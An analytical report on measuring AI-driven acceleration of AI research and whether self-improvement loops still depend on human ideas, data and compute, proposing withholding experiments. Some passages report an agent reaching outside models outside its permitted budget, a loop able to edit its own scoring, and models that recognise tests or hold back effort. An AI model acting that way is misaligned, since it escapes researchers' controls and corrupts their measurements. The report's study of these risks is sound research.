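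Naam argues that progress requires more and more research effort. Suppose a laboratory triples its effort every year and its models gain 15 points every year. The extra effort only offsets the growing difficulty of research, so the gains don't speed up. If the laboratory then stops hiring and AI provides the annual tripling instead, AI will be doing a great deal of research, but the models will still gain 15 points a year. Naam suggests that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current pace.

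Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration now looks weaker, although an effect as small as METR's lowest estimate of 1.1 would be easy to miss. The size of the gap is also uncertain. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, each extra point on the Epoch index raises research effort by about 9%, and closing the gap would require about 15%. On those figures, the feedback would need to strengthen by a factor of less than two. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data are needed.

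But METR's result doesn't refute Naam's main argument, because Anthropic's inputs kept growing throughout the period. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is important for predicting what Anthropic will do next, but it is much less informative about what would happen if the company stopped adding chips and people, because those additions may be keeping a bottleneck from appearing.

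### Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra explains, the July 2026 version has two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the increase came from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

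Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR used numbers in that version to calculate an acceleration factor of 1.97 on one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

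Cotra concluded in early November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The company had told investors that it might do so imminently. On 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The choice of comparison could explain some of the disagreement. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a slow stretch for Anthropic. The policy instead compares it with the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. Suppose Anthropic's models now gain 29 points a year, after averaging 15 in the earlier period and 18 in its fastest sustained stretch. Recent progress is then 1.9 times the average rate but only 1.6 times the fastest.

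A safety policy can reasonably rely on expectations and plausible causes, because waiting for proof could mean acting too late. But evidence that justifies a precaution may be far too weak to establish decoupling. For example, a forecast that progress will double can meet the policy's threshold before anyone has observed the doubling.

Even if a doubling in the rate of progress were measured well and certainly caused by AI, it would not show that AI could keep improving itself without outside inputs. The policy's test is whether AI has changed the rate of progress, but decoupling depends on what happens to that rate when an input stops.

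### Three laboratories with the same scores

Three imaginary laboratories, A, B and C, publish identical results. Their models gain 15 points in the first year, 15 in the second and 30 in the third. AI writes nearly all the code at each laboratory, and all three buy more chips and human-made training data every year. An evaluator who looked only at scores and spending would see annual gains double in the third year at all three laboratories and would have no reason to think the causes differed.

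But the three laboratories sped up for different reasons. Laboratory A sped up because extra research compute let it run far more experiments, while most of its new data repeated what it already had. Laboratory B sped up because experts supplied difficult new problems, while many of its new chips ran experiments that taught it little. Laboratory C sped up because better models designed better training tasks and experiments for their successors. It also bought chips and data as a precaution, but they made almost no difference.

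At the start of the fourth year, each laboratory splits its work into three equal programmes. One continues as before, one gets no further increase in research compute, and one gets no new human-made data. Everything else stays the same.

| Points gained in year four | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Laboratory C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing withheld | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| No increase in research compute | 16 | 29 | 29 |
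| No new human-made data | 29 | 12 | 29 |

Laboratory A loses nearly half its yearly gain without more compute, and laboratory B loses 60% of its gain without new data. Laboratory C barely slows down in either case, so its loop appears not to need new human-made data or growth in research compute, at least for a year. But researchers still chose which problems to work on in all three programmes, so the results don't show whether laboratory C's loop could also do without their ideas.

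## Records of how much AI research people still do

A laboratory's invoices show how many chips and how much training data it buys, but not how much it relies on its own researchers' ideas. To find out whether a self-improvement loop still needs those ideas, outsiders have to look at records of who wrote the code, who chose the experiments and how people spent their time. Anthropic published several such records in 2026. Most of them measure the share of the work that AI does, which could approach 100% even if people still supplied every important idea.

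### Who wrote the code

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%. Engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Neither figure is exact, even as a measure of code. The 80% is probably too low, because Anthropic can't trace everything Claude wrote and some of the remainder came from automatic tools, not people. The eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, as Anthropic acknowledges, because it counts lines regardless of quality.

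A bigger problem is that code records don't show who chose what to work on, which method to use or which results to keep. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model learns too little from long documents, thinks of a fix and asks Claude to build it. Claude writes 2,000 lines and runs the test, and the researcher decides to merge the change. The next day Claude notices another weakness, thinks of a fix and writes another 2,000 lines, which the researcher merges without comment. The code records for both days show 2,000 lines written by Claude and merged by the researcher, although the idea came from the researcher on the first day and from Claude on the second.

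In May 2026, people apparently still normally supplied the ideas. An Anthropic employee said that "humans have ideas", which the models then build and test about ten times faster than before. METR's assessment that autumn was similar. According to Globaia's summary, most of the speed-up came from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

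### Rating each kind of research task

A list of everything researchers do would be more informative than a count of code. Tadepalli had no such list, so had to estimate AI's share of research tasks from time horizons. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* is a first attempt at such a list, named after the standard tool economists use to break jobs down into tasks. It covers more than sixty tasks in six categories, and Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

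In September 2026, Anthropic published ratings of its own research, using Epoch AI's scale. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of that work AI did.

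By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work reached the top level, at which AI needs no people.

The significance of the rise to 26% depends on what "leads" means. IT之家 describes this level as AI doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Under that definition, Claude could lead every task in the laboratory and still depend on people for ideas, because the idea might be in the instruction. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, instead explains the term as AI making more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. A rise to 26% under this second definition would be much stronger evidence of independence from human ideas.

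Even with a clear definition, an average over all the work could hide the part that matters most. Choosing a research direction might take 1% of a laboratory's working hours but determine the value of the other 99%. If AI led everything except that choice, an average weighted by hours would show AI leading 99% of the work. Records therefore need to list ratings for direction-setting tasks separately.

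The method has weaknesses too. Claude was rating its own contribution, and a second copy of Claude may share the first one's mistakes. Work records also miss ideas that people have in conversation or on the way home, which probably makes the human contribution look smaller than it is.

### From more code to more research

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also think, write, run experiments and talk to each other. Thomas Kwa of METR used an economic model to estimate how much more research the extra code represents. In its simplest form,

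labour uplift = (growth in code)^β × (growth in other work)^(1 − β),

where β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what people suggested when asked, and assumes that AI gives no help with the other work. The labour uplift is then √8, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between code and other work, but the result hardly changes with other values:

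| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If other work is a bottleneck, as in the first row, researchers spend the time they save on that other work and code much less. For them to produce eight times as much code, AI must have made coding 23 times as fast. If code can replace other work, as in the last row, they code nearly all day, so a much smaller speed-up is enough. These effects almost cancel out when code output has grown about eightfold.

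This makes the estimate of labour uplift more reliable, but it also makes the growth in code very little evidence of whether the other work is necessary. In Kwa's model, if the other work stopped, research would also stop at an elasticity of one or less, however much code AI wrote. At an elasticity of two, the laboratory would keep more than two-thirds of its research output. The eightfold figure is consistent with both cases. Kwa points out that Anthropic could narrow down the elasticity by measuring how much time its researchers now spend coding.

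The estimate also depends on the new code being as useful as the old. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, and adjusting for this lowers the estimated uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the true ratio could have been from 1.2 to 2.6. Adjusting for both effects gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Some of the extra code may also be nearly useless, such as diagrams of a project that nobody would have made by hand.

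Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5, but Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, suggests that the real growth in code might be about 2.5-fold rather than eightfold once wordy and low-value code is discounted. That would make the uplift only about 1.6. AI probably helps with other work too, and if it made that work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Cotra's guess of a tenfold uplift is much higher, but it is for the effect of AI on all research work several months later.

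### Asking the staff

A company can also ask its researchers how much AI helps. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff and used much weaker models, so the same error may not occur in 2026. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites such research as a reason to doubt staff surveys. METR also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI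 could greatly accelerate research before being able to fully automate it.

Small surveys can also miss a minority view entirely. If one researcher in ten thinks a model could replace a junior colleague, a survey of 20 people has a 12% chance of including nobody who thinks so.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that once AI has taken over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their survey answers. A survey could therefore understate AI's contribution most where AI has advanced furthest.

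Anthropic's poll covered the kinds of projects that people would have worked on anyway. This is a sensible way to measure productivity, but it leaves out how those projects were chosen. To find out where ideas come from, researchers would have to ask who first suggested each of the past year's successful changes. Even then, people might disagree about who deserved credit for an idea that emerged over a long conversation with Claude.

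### Two tests of AI's ideas

A more direct test is to let AI supply the ideas and see how good they are. Anthropic did this in its April 2026 project, in which Claude agents designed every experiment. They studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

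In November, Epoch AI found that none of six models met its standard for employees on real tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

The kind of task is a more likely explanation than weaker models, because Epoch AI's six models included the two at the top of its capabilities index. Anthropic's agents had a precise problem and a score that showed whether an idea had worked. Everyday research often requires someone to decide what is worth saying, and a model has no automatic way to check whether it has chosen well.

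Neither result shows whether AI research still needs human ideas. Anthropic's agents had good ideas, but people had given them the problem and the score. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, which the score inside the experiment could not have revealed. In Epoch AI's test, the models fell short of the standard it sets for its employees' jobs. Those jobs involve studying AI rather than building it, and a self-improvement loop might keep improving with ideas that fall below that standard.

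### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested judgement in everyday research, where there is no score to aim for. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and showed Claude only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

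Anthropic picked moments when researchers had chosen badly, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would beat researchers overall only if they chose badly more than two-thirds of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, since it compares models on the same moments.

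Anthropic argues that people's remaining advantage in AI research may matter less than it seems, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does very well. It adds that ideas that change the whole field, such as the Transformer (the network design behind current language models), come years apart.

Important human ideas are plausibly rare, which would make dependence on them harder to detect. Suppose the field needs one every four years on average, and they arrive at random. A two-year period then has about a 61% chance of containing none. A laboratory could therefore go two years without an important human idea, show no sign of slowing down, and still depend on people for the next one.

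### Records that laboratories could publish

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics of AI research automation and its effects. Seven of them bear on human ideas, but each could change for other reasons:

| Metric | Change that would suggest less reliance on human ideas | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Less time designing experiments and interpreting results | A change in company priorities, or thinking that people do away from their computers |
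| Number and seniority of researchers | Fewer researchers, including senior ones | Funding, the job market or a change of strategy |
| Distribution of compute | More compute for AI agents inside the company, relative to customers | Weak customer demand, or more efficient models |
| Capital share, meaning compute as a share of research spending | A rise | Larger training runs, dearer chips or waste |
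| AI's role in major decisions | Leaders adopt AI's research priorities without changing them | Leaders who have stopped paying attention |
| Permission lists | AI may start large training runs without approval | A greater tolerance for risk |
| Trials of AI alone against people working with AI | People add nothing to the result | Unskilled participants, or tasks with unusually clear goals |

Records of how researchers spend their time would be especially useful because they would also help to estimate the elasticity in Kwa's model. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest using software to sort a researcher's on-screen activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and directing AI assistants. They would count a large shift towards working with AI as strong evidence of automation. It would be much weaker evidence that people no longer supply ideas, since directing an assistant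 includes telling it what to try.

The number of researchers can mislead in the opposite direction. People often become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them, so a laboratory may hire more researchers until AI can do the last few human tasks. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note that some observers see AI's growing role in company research as a sign that full automation is coming. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite the same report when they warn that a single human task, such as setting the overall research direction, could limit overall progress. Automating that task might greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the metrics.

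Anthropic's hiring shows how hard these numbers are to interpret. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. It also found that junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of hiring, and that managers increasingly valued autonomy and judgement over technical knowledge. *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* (Hale, 2026) adds that employees were spending more time in meetings.

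These changes would fit a company that has automated routine work and needs people for their ideas, or one that mainly needs people to keep track of its agents. Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck, and estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Growth could also explain the extra meetings, and perhaps some of the senior hiring.

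People may also contribute fewer ideas because they have lost the skill to produce them. Anthropic already raised the problem of maintaining technical expertise in a study of its own staff, from when Claude Opus 4 was among its best models. If a laboratory hires few junior researchers, it may have few experienced ones ten years later, whether or not AI self-improvement still needs them.

Compute is the easiest of these inputs for outsiders to check, and Anthropic calls it one of the most verifiable. But how compute is distributed is weak evidence of where ideas come from, because an agent that runs 1,000 variations of a researcher's idea uses far more compute than one that generates a new idea and tests it once.

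The capital share is easy to calculate, but it can rise even when people contribute as much as before. Suppose a laboratory spends $8 billion a year on research compute, $1 billion on its own researchers and $1 billion on training tasks written by outside experts. Its capital share is 80%. If it doubles its spending on compute, the share rises to 89%, although the same people are still supplying the same ideas and tasks.

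The basic measure also leaves out the human labour that goes into what a laboratory buys. If the laboratory dismissed its researchers and spent their salaries on chips, its capital share would rise to 90%, but it would still be paying $1 billion for outside experts' work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues mention a broader version, the network-adjusted capital share, which measures how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. This is much closer to what decoupling requires but would be far harder to calculate, because making chips involves thousands of suppliers.

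### Approval and insight

A laboratory may keep people involved in research long after it stops needing their ideas. In Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, most human effort moves to oversight and checking. The company might still require a person to approve every training run, even if AI could manage the run alone.

If people only approve what AI proposes, removing them would not make the research worse. It would probably make the research faster, because nobody would have to wait for approval, but it might also make it much more dangerous. If people supply necessary insight, removing them would slow the research down.

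Some of the human work at Anthropic is clearly oversight. According to IT之家, an automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review only the 50 or so most urgent. Those reviews may be vital for safety, but they are very unlikely to give the agents research ideas.

Code review is harder to classify, because finding a bug improves the research but may not add an idea. Anthropic found that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind incidents on its website claude.ai. Human reviewers had let through all the bugs behind these incidents, so the finding doesn't show that people catch bugs Claude misses.

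Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest tracking how often AI-written work turns out to have defects, and how closely people had reviewed it. These records could make human review look less useful than it is, because people probably review the riskiest work most closely. If reviewed work had just as many defects as unreviewed work, the reviews could still be very effective. Comparing tasks of similar difficulty would reduce this problem.

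Counting approvals doesn't measure human insight either. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 experiments in a month. People approve 950 of them, block 20 as unsafe and replace the other 30 with ideas of their own. If the 30 human ideas produce a third of the month's improvement, the laboratory still relies heavily on people, even though they approved 95% of the AI's proposals. If those ideas produce only about 3%, in line with their share of the experiments, people are adding little by choosing them.

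To tell whether people still contribute ideas or only approve the AI's proposals, a laboratory would need to log what the AI first proposed, what a person changed and why, and how the experiment turned out. The log would have to begin before the formal request for approval. Otherwise, a senior researcher who had already steered an agent away from a bad idea would look the same in the log as a manager who approved the new proposal without reading it.

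## Testing independence by withholding one input at a time

A laboratory could run the experiment imagined for laboratories A, B and C over several generations instead of one year. Nobody appears to have published such a test of a whole loop, but researchers have tried many of the parts.

The easiest part is controlling what each copy of the loop receives. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment in which an AI agent tries to improve a language model. The agent has no powerful chips of its own, so it has to request training, model outputs and evaluation from shared services. Each request carries a key that sets the agent's budget and what it may change, and researchers can withhold an input just by changing the key. In some runs the agent could change only the training data, in others only the scaffold, and in others the data, scaffold and training settings together.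 But each run covers a single generation, because the improved model never takes over the research.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes closer to a full loop: AIDE², a research agent that rewrites its own scaffold. Every version gets the same budget and is scored using data hidden from the agent. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749.

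Separate permissions, fixed budgets, hidden scores and the measures of progress described below come from published work. The exact rules for each arm, the combined arms, the three-generation minimum, the checks for leaks and the stopping rules are proposals that nobody has tried together.

### What each arm forbids

An arm is one copy of the loop, running under one set of rules. On the freeze date, the laboratory gives every arm the same models, code and data archive. From then on, each arm's own models do its research, so an improvement in one arm affects only that arm's next generation of models.

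| Arm | What it forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Nothing | Everything the laboratory normally uses, with a log of what arrives |
| No fresh data | Training on web pages, usage logs or sensor records from after the freeze; purchased tasks, ratings and graders; outputs of outside models | The archive, the arm's own outputs, existing checkers, people's research ideas and growing research compute |
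| No new physical results, fixed research compute | New measurements from laboratories, robots or chip tests; any increase in research compute | Old measurements, simulations, existing research compute, people's ideas and other fresh data |
| No human choice of ideas | People choosing problems, methods, experiments or training tasks; AI research that people publish after the freeze | Safety approval, other fresh data, new physical results and growing research compute |
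| Combined | Everything that two or all three of the restricted arms forbid | Whatever remains |

The ban on new data has to cover outside models and employees' and customers' usage logs, because all of these can bring in new human judgement. Employees may suggest a new kind of training task, but they may not write the tasks or grade the answers, because they could then replace the missing data by hand.

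The arm with fixed research compute withholds both new measurements and new chips, because each requires somebody to build something. If progress in that arm slows, two more arms, each withholding only one of these inputs, could help show which one caused the slowdown. In a loop that improves only software, the limit on compute would probably matter far more than the limit on measurements. Without the compute limit, the growth in research compute that Tadepalli describes could make a loop appear to sustain itself.

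Safety reviewers may block a proposed experiment only for a reason on a fixed list, and they may not suggest a better experiment. Their approvals and rejections still give the agents information. If agents propose 1,000 experiments and reviewers block 900, the reviewers have largely chosen the research. An independent reviewer should therefore check a sample of the blocked proposals, because if many were safe, people were still choosing the ideas.

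Researchers can also withhold human ideas by degrees. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In each of 19 tasks, an agent gets the training program behind the previous record. It may also get one of three kinds of hint about the next human improvement, ranging from pseudocode to a paper-style description. Comparing the agent's results with different hints and with none shows how much of the human idea it needed. But an agent may have read about old records during training, so a withholding test should use improvements that people made after the freeze and kept private.

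### Measuring progress in each arm

The main measure is each generation's score on hidden tasks. An outside group writes these after the freeze, so no arm can have trained on them. Every arm and all the earlier models attempt the same tasks, so that a harder batch isn't mistaken for slower progress.

The scores must stay hidden from the loop too. AIDE² used its hidden scores to decide which rewrites to keep, so Srikanth and colleagues needed four more benchmarks to check that the gains were general. One of the agents it produced repaired a faulty scoring program. That repair was helpful, but a loop that can edit its own scoring could also make the test easier. The scoring should therefore run on computers that no arm of the experiment can access.

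The hidden tasks must not favour arms that still have the withheld input. Predicting professionals' moves, for example, favoured the Go network trained on human games. Similarly, questions about recent events would lower the score of the arm without fresh data even if its models were just as capable, so each task should include any recent facts needed to answer it.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose another measure: how much the compute needed to reach a fixed score falls each year. If one generation needs 1,000 chip-hours of training to reach 60 points and the next needs 500, efficiency has doubled. This measure doesn't require increasingly difficult tests, but it can miss abilities that appear only above 60 points.

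The last measure is the cost of the next improvement. METR estimated this for the NanoGPT speedrun, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. Since May 2024, 82 recorded improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model both suggested roughly 16 hours of human work for each one-percent speedup, or about $2,500. A 33-fold speedup would take about 350 such steps, or 5,600 hours of work. METR calls the estimate very uncertain.

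The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so any estimate of the effort required has to include failures. Public reports usually leave them out. METR (2026) warns in a July note that reports of AI's contributions to such problems are biased towards successes. In a withholding test, each arm should log every attempt, including those its agents abandon.

### Three generations with frozen data

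The length of the test can completely change its result. In the following example, an unrestricted loop gains ten points in every generation. Two other loops get no fresh data during the test. One has a large store of unused material, and the other normally uses only a little fresh data in each generation.

| Points gained | Unrestricted | Data frozen, large store | Data frozen, small steady need |
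|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Generation 2 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Generation 3 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 30 | 17 | 27 |

After one generation, both frozen loops keep 90% of the normal pace, but by the third, the loop with the store keeps only 20%. It is still learning from practice problems bought before the freeze, and by then nearly all of them are too easy or impossible for its models. A researcher who stopped after one generation would call both loops nearly independent of fresh data.

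The total is also misleading. The loop has almost stopped improving without fresh data, but 17 points out of 30 makes it look able to sustain more than half the normal pace. The test should therefore compare each generation separately.

Restoring the data in a fourth generation would help confirm the cause. If the gain returns to about ten points, the loop had been short of data. If it stays near two, something else has probably gone wrong, such as a bad change that every later model inherited.

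Three generations may still be too few. A larger archive might last for five, so a successful test shows only that a loop kept pace for as long as the test ran. A laboratory could find out sooner whether the archive is running out by giving some frozen arms only half or a quarter of it. If those arms slow down earlier, the full archive is probably running out too.

### Why combined arms are necessary

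One input can sometimes substitute for another. In the next example, people respond to a shortage of data by inventing better ways to use the archive, and agents respond to a shortage of human ideas by studying new examples of their models' errors.

| Points gained in one generation | People choose ideas | No human choice of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data arrives | 10 | 9 |
| Data frozen | 9 | 3 |

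Each restriction alone reduces the gain by one point, so if the losses simply added up, the gain under both restrictions would be eight points. The actual gain is three. Researchers who tested only one restriction at a time would conclude that the loop barely needed either input, and would miss that restricting both reduces the gain by seven points.

The opposite can happen when two inputs are useful only together. If a loop normally gains ten points and people's ideas need extra compute to test them, removing the ideas might reduce the gain by six points, holding compute fixed might also reduce it by six, and doing both might still reduce it by only six. Adding the two separate losses would then predict that the loop gets two points worse, although it would still gain four.

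A laboratory can also replace a withheld input by spending more on the others. If it saves $10 million by buying no new tasks, it could hire more researchers with the money, and the frozen arm would then test whether extra researchers can make up for the missing tasks instead of whether the system can improve without either. To prevent this, the laboratory should leave the savings unspent and keep the other inputs on the same schedule in every arm.

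Three restrictions give eight possible arms, including the unrestricted one. Starting with the arm that has all three restrictions could save money, because the others would be less urgent if it kept pace. But that arm would be the most dangerous to run.

### Noisy results and high costs

AIDE² shows how hard it is to compare two loops. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an agent that had already improved itself was better at driving further improvement. They had it and the human-developed agent rewrite the same research agent, with three 50-step runs for each. Final scores averaged 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-developed one. The self-improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the human-developed one after about 40, but the runs varied too much to tell whether this difference was due to chance.

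Noise builds up in such a loop because a rewrite may be selected after a lucky search or a lucky score, and every later version then builds on that rewrite. Srikanth and colleagues judged that enough extra runs to settle the matter would cost too much.

The differences to look for may also be small. *SelfSearch* (2026) describes another self-improving agent. Making the original agent write every change lowered its average success by 1.7 percentage points with one language model and 2.9 with another. If s is the typical variation between runs (the standard deviation) and d is the difference to detect, a test with an 80% chance of detecting it needs roughly

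16 × (s/d)²

runs in each arm. With a variation of two points, a two-point difference takes about 16 runs per arm and a one-point difference takes 64. The eight-point gap in the third generation of the frozen-data example would be obvious in a handful. Longer tests can therefore need fewer runs, because a real dependence has time to grow.

A study can fail to find a difference even when the loop depends on the withheld input. With three runs per arm, a frozen loop might appear to keep 95% of the normal pace, but with a confidence interval from 60% to 130%, which is compatible with a serious dependence. The laboratory should decide in advance how much slowing it would accept. If it would accept 10%, it should claim independence only if the whole interval lies above 90%.

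Small sets of tasks make the problem worse. Meng and colleagues had the model Qwen3.8-27B try to improve itself. Training raised its score on six tasks from 58% to 75%, but across all 37 tasks the chosen version scored 0.4 points lower than the original.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives a rough idea of the cost at small scale. Over two weeks, two agents did about 10,000 training runs on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps, and beat the human record of 2,990 steps by reaching 2,930. This took about 14,000 chip-hours on H200s. A test with eight arms, three generations and three repeats would need 72 such projects, or about a million chip-hours, which would cost $2.5 million at an assumed $2.50 an hour. If each generation meant training a leading model for $1 billion, the same design would cost $72 billion.

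A leading laboratory could therefore run the full design only with small models. For large ones, it might compare the unrestricted loop with a single frozen arm, which would reveal only a large difference.

### Whether small tests apply to large models

Small-scale experiments are useful only if their results also hold for larger models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* points out that some algorithms save proportionately more computing power in larger models. An arm might therefore find an idea that would be valuable in a large model but get no credit for it, because the idea looks useless in the small model used for scoring.

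Many small tests also rely on a large model to do the research. Prime Intellect's agents ran on leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while the model they trained was tiny. The experiment shows that those agents can find improvements, but the tiny model could never replace them as researchers. To test a real self-improvement loop, each arm would have to start with a model good enough to do some research, then have that model's successors take over the research.

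One way to check for such problems is to repeat the test with models of several sizes. If a frozen arm keeps 90% of the normal pace at the smallest size, 80% at ten times that size and 70% at a hundred times, the smallest model's result is weak evidence that a leading model would also keep 90%. If the arm keeps about 85% at every size, the results from small models are a more believable guide to larger ones.

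### Leaks

If a withheld input still reaches the restricted arm unnoticed, that arm will look more independent than it is. Meng and colleagues' offline run shows how this can happen. The agent could change only its training data and had no public internet access, but its computers could still download software packages, which other people write and update. It could also collect training examples from Claude Opus 5, the model doing the research. The stricter rules proposed here would count those examples as help from an outside model.

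The offline run ended with 21 successes in 267 attempts, compared with 28 for the starting model. A matching run with internet access ended with 23 successes, so the agent did badly either way. Without the online run for comparison, researchers could easily have blamed the offline result on the missing connection.

Agents may also find channels left open by accident. In another run, an agent reached outside models without using its permitted budget. A monitoring system detected this, and Meng and colleagues stopped the run and excluded it from their results. A withholding test needs the same constant monitoring, because one undetected channel could invalidate months of work.

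Two checks could help detect leaks after they happen. Testers could ask the models in a frozen arm about minor events since the freeze. A score well above chance would mean that new data had reached them. Testers could also plant invented facts in forbidden sources and search the arm's outputs for them. Neither check would reliably detect a researcher from the unrestricted arm describing an idea to someone who works on a restricted one, so each arm should have its own staff.

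Models that recognise a test, or that hold back effort during one, could also distort the results of any arm.

### People who won't work without AI

Participants can undermine a controlled study by avoiding one of its conditions. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to repeat its early-2025 experiment on developers' productivity. It recruited 57 experienced developers, asked them to submit tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

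More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more reluctant.

This kind of selection can hide most of AI's effect. A developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. If AI cuts three of them to one hour each and doesn't change the rest, it saves 27 of the 100 hours. But if the developer leaves those three tasks out of the study, the study would show no saving.

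METR's raw estimates were that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers from the earlier study and by 4% for new recruits, but both were compatible with no effect. METR believes the true speedup was probably larger, but considers the data only very weak evidence of how much larger.

Researchers at an AI laboratory might behave similarly. They could save their most promising projects for the unrestricted arm, or quietly help an arm meant to work without their ideas. The laboratory could reduce this by listing the projects before randomly assigning them, and by counting unfinished projects in the results. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. It could also assign each person, rather than each task, to an arm, but then even more people might refuse.

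Another way around the problem is to vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest for their proposed experiment on labour and compute. Agents don't turn down an assignment over low pay, and a laboratory can run as many identical copies as it can afford. But this version of the experiment would not show what people contribute that agents can't.

Surveys are even easier to run, but they ask people to imagine how they would have done without the input. In May, METR (2026) reported that technical workers typically thought AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how much people had overestimated AI's help in the past.

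### Interruptions that nobody planned as tests

Sometimes an input stops for reasons unrelated to testing, and outsiders can treat the interruption as a natural experiment. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it now trains its leading models without live internet access, as a safety measure. If those models keep improving as fast as before, they evidently don't need to browse the web during training.

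That would be weak evidence about fresh data in general. OpenAI can still download new web pages before training starts, buy new tasks and learn from what its customers do. A slowdown would also be hard to interpret, because the company paused training and added safety reviews at around the same time. There is no matching run with internet access, and outsiders don't know how much the earlier models used it.

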